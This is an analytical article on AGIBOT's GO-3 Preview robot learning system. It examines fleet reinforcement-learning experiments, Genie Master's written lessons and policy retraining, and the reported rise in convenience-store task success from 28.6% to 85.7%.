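Suppose the recordings contain ten ways of continuing after a robot has picked up a teapot awkwardly. The critic gives seven of them 0.1 and the other three 0.9. Their average is 0.34, which would suggest that recovery is unlikely. With τ at 0.8, the formula selects 0.9, because some of the recordings show that recovery is possible. With τ at 0.6, it selects 0.1. The system lowers τ when the estimates are uncertain, so that a few lucky recoveries have less influence on the result.

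The policy then shifts towards movements that the critic scores highly:

π*(A | s) ∝ π_β(A | s) · exp(Q(s, A) / λ)

π_β is the original policy, trained on demonstrations, and λ limits how far the new one may move away from it. With λ at 2, the value in the experiments, a movement scoring 0.9 becomes about one and a half times as likely relative to one scoring 0.1. That is a gentle push for any single second, but a four-minute job contains 240 of them. The policy produces each movement by gradually cleaning up random noise, and tracing the critic's signal back through every step of that process would be slow and unstable. The researchers use a method called adjoint matching to turn the signal into a simpler training target for each step.

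Human corrections go into the same pool as all other data, with the operator's movement recorded as A. Their credit depends on how the attempt ended. If an attempt ends with tea spilled on the floor, for example, the correction gets no credit, whereas RECAP would have labelled it positive.

### Sixteen robots, eight tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 16 G1 robots and eight tasks, using one policy for all eight. Four tasks were versions of grocery restocking. The others were longer jobs of three to five minutes: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The robots practised for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, and the learner sent out new weights every 50 training steps.

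| Policy | Grocery tasks | Long jobs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, no practice | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after the four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The last two rows show separately how much the policy gained from older recordings and how much it gained while working. For the long jobs, each accounts for about half of the total gain. For the grocery tasks, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.97 before the robots began their four hours of practice, which left little to improve. The older recordings included 128 hours of earlier policies at work, so some of the gain from those recordings also came from robot experience.

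The paper reports an overall average success rate of 95%, but human evaluators scored the long jobs step by step, giving one point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and zero for a failure. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot finished every job with small flaws or retries in some steps, or that 9% of steps failed outright. In the second case, a six-step job would go entirely right only about 57% of the time, if failures were independent.

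The comparison with RECAP and HG-DAgger also reflects differences in training data, not just learning rules. Learning while Deploying trained on 316 hours of older attempts and deliberate failures in addition to the demonstrations. The other two methods started from the demonstrations and added their own robot runs, about 120 robot-hours for RECAP and 60 for HG-DAgger. In a better-controlled test, the researchers changed only one part of the design, replacing the spread of values with a single estimate. The score for long jobs after practice fell from 0.91 to 0.78, which is good evidence that using a spread of values matters.

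### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet cable

*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports the year's strongest result for speed of learning, but on a much smaller problem. The company leaves the large policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the policy's movements during the most delicate part of a task. This network runs on the robot and can update hundreds of times a second.

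Fifteen minutes of robot data were enough for plugging in an Ethernet cable, although resets and other overhead stretched the session to two hours. The median insertion then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original policy and 146 for a person steering the robot. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than any human demonstration in the data, so a policy that only copied demonstrations would have had no examples of that speed.

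This makes it more plausible that a robot could fix one awkward movement, such as hooking a bag onto a crowded rack, during a working day. SOP and Learning while Deploying address a different problem, which is improving many tasks together without making any of them worse. Physical Intelligence has also tested a slower method, adding data from working robots to its model's pre-training. When it added laundry data from a partner company, Weave, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

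### How much people still did

Neither of AGIBOT's two papers reports how often people took over during practice. That rate matters because a robot that needs correcting every two minutes requires far more supervision than one that needs it twice an hour. A figure is available for the box experiment with RECAP, where people intervened in 360 of every 960 attempts (37.5%).

People also did much of the work before practice began. Learning while Deploying started with 652.5 hours of recordings, including 336.6 hours of expert demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which operators steered robots into difficult situations to show what failure looked like. Those two sets amount to nearly nine hours of human-guided recording for each robot-hour of practice in the experiment. A company can reuse the recordings for other customers, but a new kind of job would need new ones.

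Operators also reset the scene between trials in the SOP experiments, and the published output per hour excludes the time this took. Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous because people reset scenes, mark outcomes and intervene. In a shop, customers do some of the resetting by emptying the shelves, but the robot gets no automatic signal of whether a bag is hanging properly.

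Wang and colleagues add that their learning method doesn't explicitly account for safety. The reward depends on whether the job succeeded, so a robot that brushes against someone's arm while filling the cooler could earn the same reward as one that avoids contact.

### What carries over to GO-3 Preview

Given these studies, a large improvement within five days is plausible. Four robots reached 80% on grocery tasks in 72 minutes, and both AGIBOT systems improved policies that had already trained on many hours of similar work. The studies also suggest that results depend heavily on the starting policy, so a better pre-trained model such as GO-3 Preview might gain more from the same practice.

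The claim that store robots improved without demonstrations or a human in the loop goes further than SOP and Learning while Deploying, which both let people take over from the robots. Collective Experience Learning, which AGIBOT says it built into GO-3 Preview, removes those human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes it as building on both studies but using its own learning algorithm.

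No public source shows that GO-3 Preview's learning loop uses the algorithms of SOP or Learning while Deploying, and it's risky to assume so because its architecture is different. Adjoint matching requires a policy that produces movements by removing noise, and AGIBOT hasn't disclosed whether GO-3 Preview's inverse-dynamics model works that way. The new architecture might make some failures easier to learn from. If a robot knocks a cup off a counter, the recording still correctly shows which movements lead from a standing cup to a fallen one, so the inverse-dynamics model could learn from it without a success label. The visual planner would still need to learn not to aim for a fallen cup.

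## Practice on a hundred robots: the controlled experiments

Genie Evolver, AGIBOT's post-training system, lets GO-3 Preview practise on real robots, in a physics simulator and in a world model. NetEase's launch-day article uses tabletop curling to explain why AGIBOT wants all three.

### Three ways to practise curling

In the game, the robot slides a stone across a table. It tries to knock the opponent's stone out of the scoring circle and leave its own inside. Small errors matter, because under constant friction a stone slides a distance of

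d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed at release, μ is the friction between stone and table, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot releases a stone 5% too fast, a throw meant to cover 1.5 metres goes about 15 centimetres too far.

Practice on a real table always has the right physics, including the effects of a scratch or a slight slope, but it is slow and expensive. Someone has to put the stones back after each throw, the arm wears out, and a bad movement can break something.

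A simulator resets the table instantly. It can also vary the friction, the starting positions and the way stones collide. This helps because a 10% drop in friction would send the same 1.5-metre throw about 17 centimetres too far. AGIBOT (2026) says its open simulator, Genie Sim 3.0, covers more than 200 tasks in over 100,000 scenarios. But engineers have to describe the physics, and a crumpled bag of crisps is much harder to describe than a curling stone.

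A world model learns from recordings how scenes change, so nobody has to write down the physics of the bag. In April, AGIBOT said that its Genie Envisioner 2.0 could generate stable scenes lasting minutes, score the robot's attempts itself and support reinforcement learning inside the generated scenes. No public source confirms that this is the world model in Genie Evolver. A learned model can also contain errors that make the robot worse with practice. If the generated stones stop slightly too early, the robot will learn to throw too hard.

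Outside evidence suggests that practice inside a world model can still help. *PrimeSim* (2026) trained a policy entirely in such a model and then tested it in a separate physics simulator, where its success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2% after 200 training steps. The world model's estimate of the policy's progress was accurate, rising from 60.1% to 71.9%. However, *PrimeSim* kept the training short and did not test the policy on a real robot.

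AGIBOT says GO-3 Preview practised curling for a few hours on real equipment and in the world model, and then won more often than ordinary human players. The launch coverage doesn't include the win rate, the number of games or a description of the opponents, so it is unclear how well the robot played. It also gives no result from before the practice, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How CEL uses a failure

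The real-robot part of Genie Evolver is much better documented. It relies on Collective Experience Learning (CEL), which AGIBOT developed with Tsinghua University and the computing company Infinigence AI. *Learning from Fleet Experience* defines CEL as learning in which robots pool experience from their work to improve a shared policy, which all of them then receive.

Suppose a robot is packing a phone into its box, and the lid topples over as the robot tries to close it. The algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), handles this in four steps.

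An operator marks each run as a success or a failure, and successful runs go into a shared store. The run with the toppled lid serves only as a search query, so the policy never copies its movements.

**Describing each moment.** The software turns every frame of a recording into a list of numbers:

z_t = [ h_t / ‖h_t‖ ; s_t / ‖s_t‖ ]

h_t summarises the camera images, s_t holds the joint positions, and dividing each by its length stops either from dominating. Two moments have similar values of z when the scenes look alike and the arms are in similar positions, even if they come from different robots.

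**Finding successes that resemble the failure.** FERT takes up to three seconds of the failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. It then searches every stored success for the stretch with the lowest average distance from this clip:

c = (1/M) · Σ ‖z_i(failure) − z_p(i)(success)‖

M is the number of frames in the clip, and p(i) is the frame of the successful run that matches frame i of the clip. The match must move forward by one or two frames at a time, so the successful stretch can last up to about twice as long as the clip. FERT keeps the ten closest matches and adds one second of movement before and after each. For the toppled lid, these should be ten recordings of a lid going on properly.

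**Updating the policy.** The policy trains on successful movements in one-second stretches, and each stretch has a weight w that sets how often training uses it:

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + overlap

The overlap is 1 if the stretch lies entirely within a retrieved segment and 0 if it lies outside. New stretches start with a weight of 0.5. After one lid falls, a retrieved lid movement has a weight of 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while other new stretches drop to 0.44, so training uses the lid movement about 3.3 times as often as each of them. The weight keeps growing as long as lids keep falling, then fades once they stop.

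This is simpler than training a value function to score every second of a run. But FERT only finds moments that look similar and doesn't work out what caused the failure, so 网易's description of the system as analysing the context of failures could suggest more understanding than there is. If the robot puts the phone case in crookedly and the lid won't close a minute later, the clip will show the lid, and training will emphasise lid movements even though the mistake was in placing the case.

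The researchers also give a mathematical argument for concentrating on weak points. Their simplified model has independent stages, and stage k fails with probability φ_k. The whole job succeeds with probability

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)(1 − φ₃)…

In this model, a small update towards a successful movement from stage k improves J in proportion to φ_k². Extra practice on a stage that fails 30% of the time therefore improves J nine times as much as the same practice on a stage that fails 10% of the time. The proof covers a single small update and assumes that retrieval favours the stages that fail most.

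An experiment with 16 robots tested whether retrieval helps. On phone packaging, the policy started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with the full method. When the researchers turned retrieval off and trained on all successes equally, it fell to 64.2%, so copying successes indiscriminately made the policy worse. The method is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried six altered versions, including the one without retrieval, and four finished below the starting policy.

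### Phone packaging with four to 96 robots

Phone packaging has ten steps and takes a G2 robot two to three minutes. The robot puts a manual, cable, charger, phone case and phone in their places, passing the charger from one gripper to the other in mid-air, and then closes the lid. An attempt fails if the robot skips a step, does the steps in the wrong order, makes no progress for more than eight seconds or misses the same grasp three times in a row.

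The researchers trained the same starting policy separately with fleets of different sizes, giving each robot the same amount of time. They then tested each policy 120 times on two G2 robots that had not been used in training.

| Policy | Success rate | Failures in 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% | 25 |
| After practice with 4 robots | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 robots | 70.8% | 35 |
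| 16 robots | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 robots | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 robots | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 robots | 98.3% | 2 |

AGIBOT's two best-known results for CEL come from this table. The rise from 50.8% to 98.3% compares the smallest fleet with the largest. The fall from 25 failures to 2 compares the starting policy with the largest fleet. This is a much smaller gain, because 25 failures in 120 attempts is a success rate of 79.2%. 网易 presents the results as if they came from separate tests, but they share the same task and final policy. 钛媒体's *智元发布CEL群体经验学习*, a news item from 3 November, gives a third comparison, a rise from 86.7% to 98.3%, which starts from the 16-robot result.

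Practice itself raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, a gain too large to explain by chance in the tests. The final policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, so its true success rate is probably between 94% and 99.5%, compared with about 71% to 86% for the starting policy. The results with 64 and 96 robots differ by only four failures, which could easily be chance.

Practice with only four or eight robots made the policy worse. The researchers suggest that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match the failures they encountered. The published settings support this explanation. The system uses one training process for every four robots, and each process stores 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packaging runs. Four robots would have about 100 successes to search, while 96 robots could have about 2,400.

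### What a larger fleet changes

The experiment varied the size of the fleet while keeping the task, starting policy, learning method and time per robot the same. But more robots working for the same time also produce more experience. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break, and used about 660 robot-hours, whereas four robots would have used about 28. The larger fleet also had more storage and more computers for training.

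So the table doesn't show whether 96 robots learn better than four robots that practise 24 times as long. Variety probably matters somewhat, because each robot has slightly different joints, cameras and surroundings. In the earlier stage of training with human corrections, practice on a single robot reduced the success rate on a phone-charging task from 15.8% to 0.8%. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A comparison with equal total robot-hours would separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of practice.

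The paper also reports only one trained policy for each fleet size. Repeating the tests 120 times makes the measurement of each policy more reliable, but a policy's performance could still depend on chance in training.

The long run gives good evidence that a fleet of this size can keep working. The robots made 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted the affected robot while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. The researchers then used the day's records to estimate how other designs would have performed. If each fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the robots would have completed 86% as many attempts. If every update had waited for the slowest robot, they would have completed 33% as many.

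CEL removes the need for experts who can steer a robot through a difficult movement. But people still watched for safety throughout the run, and someone had to reset each robot's table about every four minutes.

### The other four tasks

The researchers trained and tested a separate policy for each of five tasks, though some summaries mention only the phone boxes. They also asked six people to do the same tasks by steering the robots remotely.

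| Task | Largest fleet | Before CEL | After CEL | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The phone-charging result is the most impressive, with failures falling from 48 to 3 in 120 attempts. Flower arranging had little room to improve and went from two failures to one. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Corrections from operators had produced a larger gain before CEL began, raising the average from 36.3% to 81.0%. In the phone-packaging recordings from that earlier stage, people were steering the robot in 58% of the frames.

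The policies beat the human operators by 16.7 percentage points on average. 钛媒体 mistakenly reports this as the largest margin, which was 25.8 points, on phone charging. The operators worked through a robot's cameras and grippers, so the comparison doesn't show how the robot would do against someone packing a phone by hand. Skill varied widely among the operators. In phone packaging, two of the six each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, while one succeeded in only five.

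CEL also beat two other learning methods on every task, but they had far less experience to learn from. For phone packaging, RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method of labelling good and bad movements, trained for one round on 458 new runs and finished at 75.0%, below its starting point. RLT, which trains a small network to adjust a fixed policy, reached 85.0% with one robot and about 40 complete runs, during which people steered about 40% of the time. That nearly matches CEL with 16 robots. RLT might work better for a company with one robot and a skilled operator, while CEL makes more sense for one with dozens of robots and few experts.

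### Post-training or learning on the job

Press reports disagree about where CEL belongs. 网易 places it in Genie Evolver, under post-training. Shanghai Observer reports that Ren Guanghui assigned post-deployment learning to a different product, Genie Master. But 齐 treats CEL as part of the model's ability to evolve after deployment. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a report on the store livestream, likewise describes CEL as turning every success and failure in real work into shared learning material.

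The published experiments fit the first description better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* follows a common research usage in which "deployment" means robots carrying out tasks with the current policy. But all 96 robots worked at a single data-collection site, with operators and a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the computers that trained the policy. The robots also ran π0 instead of GO-3 Preview.

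The algorithm does not require such a site. A robot in a shop could upload its runs and receive the updated policy in the same way, but it would encounter far more kinds of product than one phone box.

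## How a deployed robot turns a mistake into a lesson

When a shop robot can't hang a product on its hook, it needs another method long before a retrained policy is ready. Genie Master, the agent software above GO-3 Preview, is responsible for finding one. AGIBOT says the software saves what worked as a written instruction for later shifts, and that recordings of the episode also help retrain the policy. No technical paper or manual for Genie Master appears to be public, so outsiders know about it from launch reports and interviews with AGIBOT's executives.

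### From a plan to a second try

Suppose a shop manager asks a robot to fill the crisps rack. Genie Master divides the job into steps, such as fetching the bags, finding an empty hook and hanging a bag on it. For each step, it calls a skill that the policy already has, and GO-3 Preview produces the movements. The software then checks the result. If the bag is on the floor, the software looks for the cause, chooses another way to do the step and calls the policy again. It also records the problem, the change and the outcome.

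Shanghai Observer adds that Genie Master keeps track of progress and resumes work after an interruption. Customers interrupt often, and if one asks for a cola when the robot has hung seven of twelve bags, the robot should come back to the eighth. A policy that works only from the current images and an instruction has no record of the seven bags already hung.

The planner's choices can be detailed. In 新智元's account of a robot restocking a shelf, the planner decides which bag to take first, at what angle to take it and how to turn the wrist afterwards. GO-3 Preview converts those decisions into joint angles and torques, and uses touch and vision to adjust the grip force.

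Other developers also put a planner on top of a policy, or try to combine the two. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), which presents a single model for the whole job, gives the usual reason, which is that policies are good at producing movements but often weak at spatial reasoning, long plans and judging whether their own actions worked. *ABot-AgentOS* describes an agent layer with planning, skill execution, several stages of checking and a memory that stores more than text. Its developers also built a test for such systems, with more than 200 tasks in 16 simulated scenes, which they score from the record of the agent's actions. AGIBOT has published no test of this kind for Genie Master.

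AGIBOT's earlier deployment software, Genie Studio Agent, relied on people to plan the robot's work. The company's announcement describes a visual tool with ready-made templates that customers without technical training could use to set up a workflow. Such a workflow can handle a fallen bag if its designer anticipated one. Genie Master is supposed to find a response that nobody wrote in advance.

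### What passes between planner and policy

AGIBOT connects the two layers through the Embodied Execution Protocol (EEP). According to 新智元, the planner in older systems would send the arm a command, such as to hang a product. If the product fell, the planner received no information about why and could not give the arm more precise guidance.

EEP has four interfaces, which AGIBOT calls capability, guidance, feedback and continuity. The company doesn't appear to have published a specification, but the interfaces' purposes are fairly clear from their names and the surrounding descriptions.

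*Capability* covers what the robot can do, which the planner has to account for. A G2, for instance, has a camera on its wrist and can move one arm while the other holds a product.

The planner sends the policy *guidance*, which can be more specific than the original order, such as an instruction to approach the hook from the left.

*Feedback* goes the other way. It might show that the gripper opened on time but the bag fell, or that the camera never had a clear view of the hook.

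*Continuity* presumably keeps separate attempts connected as parts of one job, so that the robot can pause, recover and carry on.

Without feedback, a planner can do little except repeat the order. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 20%, the robot would need eight attempts to have more than an 80% chance of hanging the bag. It would drop four bags, on average, for every one it hung. The formula overestimates the robot's chances when the hook is hidden, because the attempts aren't independent. The label is still in the way on the eighth try, so the robot may fail every time for the same reason.

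Blind retries also cost more in a shop than in a simulator. In 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026), a report on a July industry forum, AGIBOT's Yao Maoqing said real-world trial and error is slow and expensive, since a single failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot.

Feedback helps the planner more when it describes what went wrong than when it only reports a failure. According to 机器之心, when a movement goes wrong, Auriga, the rival system that uses GPT-6 Astra, stops it and sends the language model the place where the arms left the planned path, the measurements and new images. It also uses the wrist camera and the state of the gripper to check whether a held object has slipped. AGIBOT hasn't described EEP's messages in comparable detail.

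The planner must then diagnose the failure correctly, because different causes need different remedies. A bag may fall because the robot couldn't see the hook, gripped the bag badly, or stood too far from the rack. Moving the camera helps only if the robot couldn't see the hook. Peng Kunfang's DoNews column *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说* (2026) describes similar work at 欧拉万象, a developer of home robots. If its robot picks up a shoe but misses the shoe rack, the company's software tries to determine whether the fault lay in spatial judgement, the wheeled base or the arms. Engineers used to make that diagnosis and then decide what data to add.

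### The hook behind the label

AGIBOT's main example of the whole process is a robot hanging a product on a small shelf hook. 紫牛新闻's *机器人打工也懂“吃一堑长一智”？* (2026), published the day AGIBOT announced Genie Master, describes the sequence.

The robot tries to hang the product, but a label blocks its view of the hook and the attempt fails. Genie Master checks the record and finds that the head camera couldn't see the hook clearly. The robot then brings its left arm close to the rack and uses the camera on that wrist for a close-up, instead of repeating the same movement. Once the software confirms the hook's position, the right hand hangs the product. The system then saves the successful method.

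AGIBOT's Ren Guanghui told Peng that the robot must also confirm that the product is hanging firmly and be able to withdraw safely if the attempt fails. A bag resting on top of the label may look fine until the robot moves away, and an arm that pulls back carelessly can sweep neighbouring bags off the rack.

The policy does not need to learn a new movement in this sequence, provided it can already bring the left arm to the rack and hang a product with the right. In the notation π_θ(A | o, g), the wrist camera improves the observation o, and the planner changes the instruction g from "hang the product" to something like "look from the left, then hang the product". The weights θ stay the same, so a robot could recover from such a failure within a minute, while a policy update takes days.

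齐 reports that the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to more than 80% when the robot worked out a new strategy for a blocked hook in a real convenience store. Because these rates are for single attempts, the improvement doesn't seem to have come from allowing more retries. But 齐 doesn't explain whether an attempt includes the close look through the wrist camera or starts after it.

Little else is known about these trials. The missing details include the number of attempts, robots, products and hooks, the time between the two measurements, and how success was judged. The number of attempts matters most. One success in five tries followed by four in five would give roughly the reported rates, but chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in ten. Ten successes in 50 followed by 40 in 50 would be strong evidence of a real change.

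The figures probably come from a different measurement than the better-known rise to 85.7%. Shanghai Observer describes the 85.7% as the rate of completing task workflows, and mentions food packing and fetching goods as well as restocking.

It is also unclear which part of the system produced the improvement. 齐 describes the hook in a passage about GO-3 Preview's ability to evolve after deployment, whereas 紫牛新闻 and 新智元 attribute the recovery to Genie Master. If AGIBOT compared attempts with and without the wrist camera on the same weights, the figure measures the effect of a better procedure, but if it also retrained the policy in between, the figure combines the effects of the procedure and the retraining.

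An automatic success check could introduce errors of its own. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 20%, and the software wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. It would record 20 real successes and four false ones, so one in six recorded successes would be wrong. At a success rate of 80%, it would record 80 real successes and only one false one. The recorded successes are therefore least reliable when the robot is worst at a task, which is also when it most needs to learn from them.

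### A written lesson

AGIBOT calls the faster of its two learning routes Harness RSI. Each robot logs its successes and failures during the shift. 新智元 reports that after the shop closes at night, a large model reviews the day's records, extracts whatever looks reusable and writes it into long-term memory. The same article calls the livestream shop a 24-hour store, so the review can't always happen after closing.

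The hook task produced a lesson that translates roughly as "for small targets with a blocked view, use the wrist camera first". It doesn't mention crisps, labels or hooks. 新智元 says another robot hanging up towels or earphone cables the next day can use the lesson without going through the same failure, analysis and retry. The article gives no success rate for either task, so it describes how the system should work more than it shows that the lesson transferred.

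When the next robot gets a job with a small, hidden target, its planner applies the lesson by reading the instruction and arranging the close look before the first attempt. According to Ren, the system summarises such experience the same day and applies it the next, using almost no training resources.

A broadly worded lesson is useful in more places but easier to misuse. Suppose the close look takes eight seconds, a robot hangs 200 products in a shift, and a label hides one hook in ten. Looking closely at only the hidden hooks takes less than three minutes per shift, but the total rises to about 27 minutes if the planner applies the lesson to every hook. The robot may also be unable to take the close look because its left hand is holding a basket or there is no room for a second arm beside the rack. A good lesson would include such exceptions, but one night's records may not contain them.

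The lesson may also be wrong. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time will still succeed at that rate after a useless change of method. If the nightly review turned every such success into a rule, the memory would fill up with useless rules. Three successes in a row would be more convincing, since luck alone would produce them less than 1% of the time. Neither 新智元 nor Ren explains how many successes AGIBOT requires, or whether a robot tests a lesson before the others receive it.

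Choosing among lessons is another problem. If six robots each produced two a night, the memory would hold more than 4,000 after a year. Some would contradict each other, and some would describe racks the shop had since replaced. The planner would need a way to find the few that fit the current job. AGIBOT hasn't disclosed how the memory handles this, or whether lessons ever expire.

### A retrained policy

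The slower route is Policy RSI, in which AGIBOT retrains GO-3 Preview's weights on recordings from the shop. A recording of the hook task contains the failed attempt, the change of method and the successful attempt. 新智元 reports that AGIBOT processes these recordings and uses them for training, so that a recovery that once needed the planner's analysis becomes a basic skill.

For the hook, the retrained policy might raise the left wrist camera as soon as a label is in the way, without an instruction from the planner. That would save time, because the language model wouldn't have to reason about the hook first. Retraining could also fix faults that instructions can't. For example, if the right hand shakes as it lines up the hole in the packaging with the hook, telling the robot to "line it up carefully" probably won't help.

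Before training, the system has to cut the miss out of the recording or mark it as something to avoid.

AGIBOT's public reinforcement-learning dataset gives an idea of the labels this requires. Annotators marked errors, interventions and the stretches in which a robot recovered, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026). When a person took over, the recording included the policy's actions before the takeover, the moment of the takeover and the correction that followed. Researchers can use these labels to train a reward model, which scores progress throughout an attempt instead of only at the end.

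In that dataset, a human operator supplied many of the corrections. In the hook case, Genie Master's change of method seems to replace the operator's correction. The policy fails, the planner guides it to a success, and the recording shows both. If this works reliably, people would no longer have to watch the robots and take over, which was one of the most expensive parts of the fleet experiments. But a planner that can only call existing skills can't demonstrate a new one, whereas a human operator can steer the arm through a movement that the policy can't make.

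Shanghai Observer reports that continuing to improve the model after deployment produced a gain of 17.7% over supervised fine-tuning alone on some difficult tasks. Public reports don't specify the training algorithm behind Policy RSI, though CEL is an obvious candidate.

Ren told Peng that a round of policy improvement usually takes a few days, depending on how much data has accumulated and on the training schedule. For the November livestream, he said AGIBOT would filter the recordings, remove identifying details and check their quality, and that the results would normally appear in later versions of the policy within one to two weeks.

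### How the two routes compare

| | Harness RSI | Policy RSI |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Written instructions in long-term memory | The policy's weights |
| Speed | Lessons take effect the next day | Usually a few days per round, or one to two weeks for the livestream data |
| Sharing among robots | Every robot whose planner reads the same memory can use the lesson | Every robot that receives the new weights has the skill |
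| Ease of undoing | Delete or rewrite one instruction | Go back to the old weights and lose the new version's other improvements |
| Likely failure | A lesson is wrong, too broad or in conflict with another | Other skills get worse as the new one improves |

The speeds come from Ren, and the account of how lessons are shared comes from 新智元. AGIBOT hasn't published tests of undoing or failure, so those entries are inferred from the difference between text and weights. The risk to other skills did appear in the CEL experiments, where practice with too few robots made a policy worse at packing phones, a change that couldn't have been undone by deleting text.

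A written lesson is also easier to inspect than a habit stored in the model's weights, which would show up only in the robot's behaviour. A shop manager who reads "use the wrist camera first" can object that the left arm keeps hitting the refrigerator door.

Lessons and retraining can help each other. If a lesson raises the number of products a robot hangs in 100 attempts from 20 to 80, the robot produces four times as many successful recordings for the policy to learn from. Retraining can then make the lesson unnecessary, which leaves the planner with one fewer instruction to consider.

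Mistakes can spread the same way. If a bad lesson makes robots grip every bag by its corner, the week's recordings will contain many corner grips, some of them successful, and the next policy may become more likely to use them. Deleting the lesson after the update wouldn't remove the behavior. Engineers would have to find the affected recordings and retrain without them, or return to the earlier weights.

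### Which steps run without people

IT之家 reports that AGIBOT's claim of "no human in the loop" applies both to recovering from a mistake and to keeping the lesson. By this account, the software handles every step from the first failed attempt to the nightly review.

The company's claims about Policy RSI are less definite. Ren did not say whether people or software do the filtering, remove identifying details and check quality. He mentioned a training schedule, which suggests that staff decide when to train. He told Peng that if the same problem keeps coming back, the remedy is to adjust the rules for observation or add training for the movement, but he did not say who chooses between them.

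People also change the planner's side of the system. During the livestream, technicians said they had noticed one robot slacking off and had given it a timed patrol, according to 新智元. Because the technicians found the problem and wrote the fix, an improvement in the robot's work that day could have come from them as well as from its own experience.

Someone has to set up the job before any of this begins, and AGIBOT sells a platform for this. 钛媒体's *智元发布具身智能作业平台Genie Studio 2.0* says the platform has three parts, for developing models, arranging tasks and monitoring robot fleets, and that a new kind of job can be set up and validated in as little as seven days. So "no human in the loop" seems to describe the robot's recovery from a failure and the writing of lessons, not the upkeep of the whole system.

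AGIBOT also hasn't named the language model in Genie Master or disclosed whether it runs in the shop or in a data centre. Both details can affect how quickly a robot recovers, how much each decision costs and how well the privacy of customers who appear in the images is protected. If AGIBOT switched to a better language model halfway through a trial, the success rate could rise even if the robots had learned nothing from their mistakes.

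The timing of weight updates creates a similar uncertainty. A five-day trial includes four nights, so written lessons could take effect four times, while AGIBOT might complete one round of policy training or none. A dated log of lessons, weight updates and manual changes would show which came before a rise in success, but AGIBOT hasn't published one.

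## The convenience-store result: from 28.6% to 85.7%

AGIBOT's main evidence that its robots improve at a customer's site is a before-and-after measurement from one convenience store in Shanghai. Shanghai Observer reports that G2 robots running Genie Master completed 28.6% of their task workflows on the first day and a steady 85.7% after the fifth. The work included packing hot food, fetching goods and restocking shelves.

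AGIBOT hasn't given the dates of the trial, but by 27 October the robots were working in a store, and 紫牛新闻 wrote that they were improving at the same kinds of job. The 85.7% result therefore came before the 24-hour livestream in November and does not measure the robots' performance there.

### What counted as a success

AGIBOT hasn't published its scoring rule, and the meaning of both percentages depends on it.

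If a workflow has five equally difficult, independent steps, a 28.6% success rate for the whole workflow corresponds to about 78% success at each step, and 85.7% corresponds to about 97%. On these assumptions, the robots were already fairly competent on the first day, and a moderate improvement at each step tripled the share of workflows completed.

Improvement on a single step could also explain the whole rise. If the robots managed one step only a third of the time and completed the rest of the task 86% of the time, getting that step right every time would triple the overall rate. Dealing with a shelf hook hidden behind a label could be such a step. But packing hot food doesn't involve a hook, so the hook was probably not the only problem.

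More retries could also raise the success rate without making the robot any more skilful. A robot with a 28.6% chance of success on each independent try would finish about 87% of its jobs if it could try each one up to six times, which is close to AGIBOT's 85.7%. According to Gasgoo, Ren Guanghui told reporters that AGIBOT tracked both task success and first-attempt success during the livestream. The company has published neither the first-attempt rate nor the number of retries for the five days.

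It is also unclear who had to finish a job for it to count as complete. Jiemian's *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验* (2026), a report on the livestream, says that when a robot breaks down or falls behind, the Genie Master software checks whether another robot has the right tool, skills and free time, then arranges a takeover or human intervention. If AGIBOT counted jobs that a person finished, the rate would overstate what the robots could do alone.

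A time limit would also make the result more meaningful. Jiemian's reporter found the robots much slower than experienced shop staff. A robot that takes ten minutes to bring a customer a cola has completed the workflow, but the customer may have left by then.

### How many attempts there may have been

No public account gives the number of workflows the robots attempted. It may have been seven, because 2/7 rounds to 28.6% and 6/7 rounds to 85.7%. The calculations below are inferences from those fractions.

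If AGIBOT divided completed workflows by attempted workflows and rounded to one decimal place, the number of attempts on the first day was either a multiple of seven or at least 185. The smallest total that gives 28.6% without being a multiple of seven is 185 attempts, with 53 successes. For 85.7%, it is 223 attempts, with 191 successes.

Both possibilities are realistic. A company might schedule seven or fourteen test runs a day, but a busy shop could supply hundreds of jobs, and the six robots in the livestream completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours. The percentages could also be averages across different kinds of work, in which case the total can't be worked out from them.

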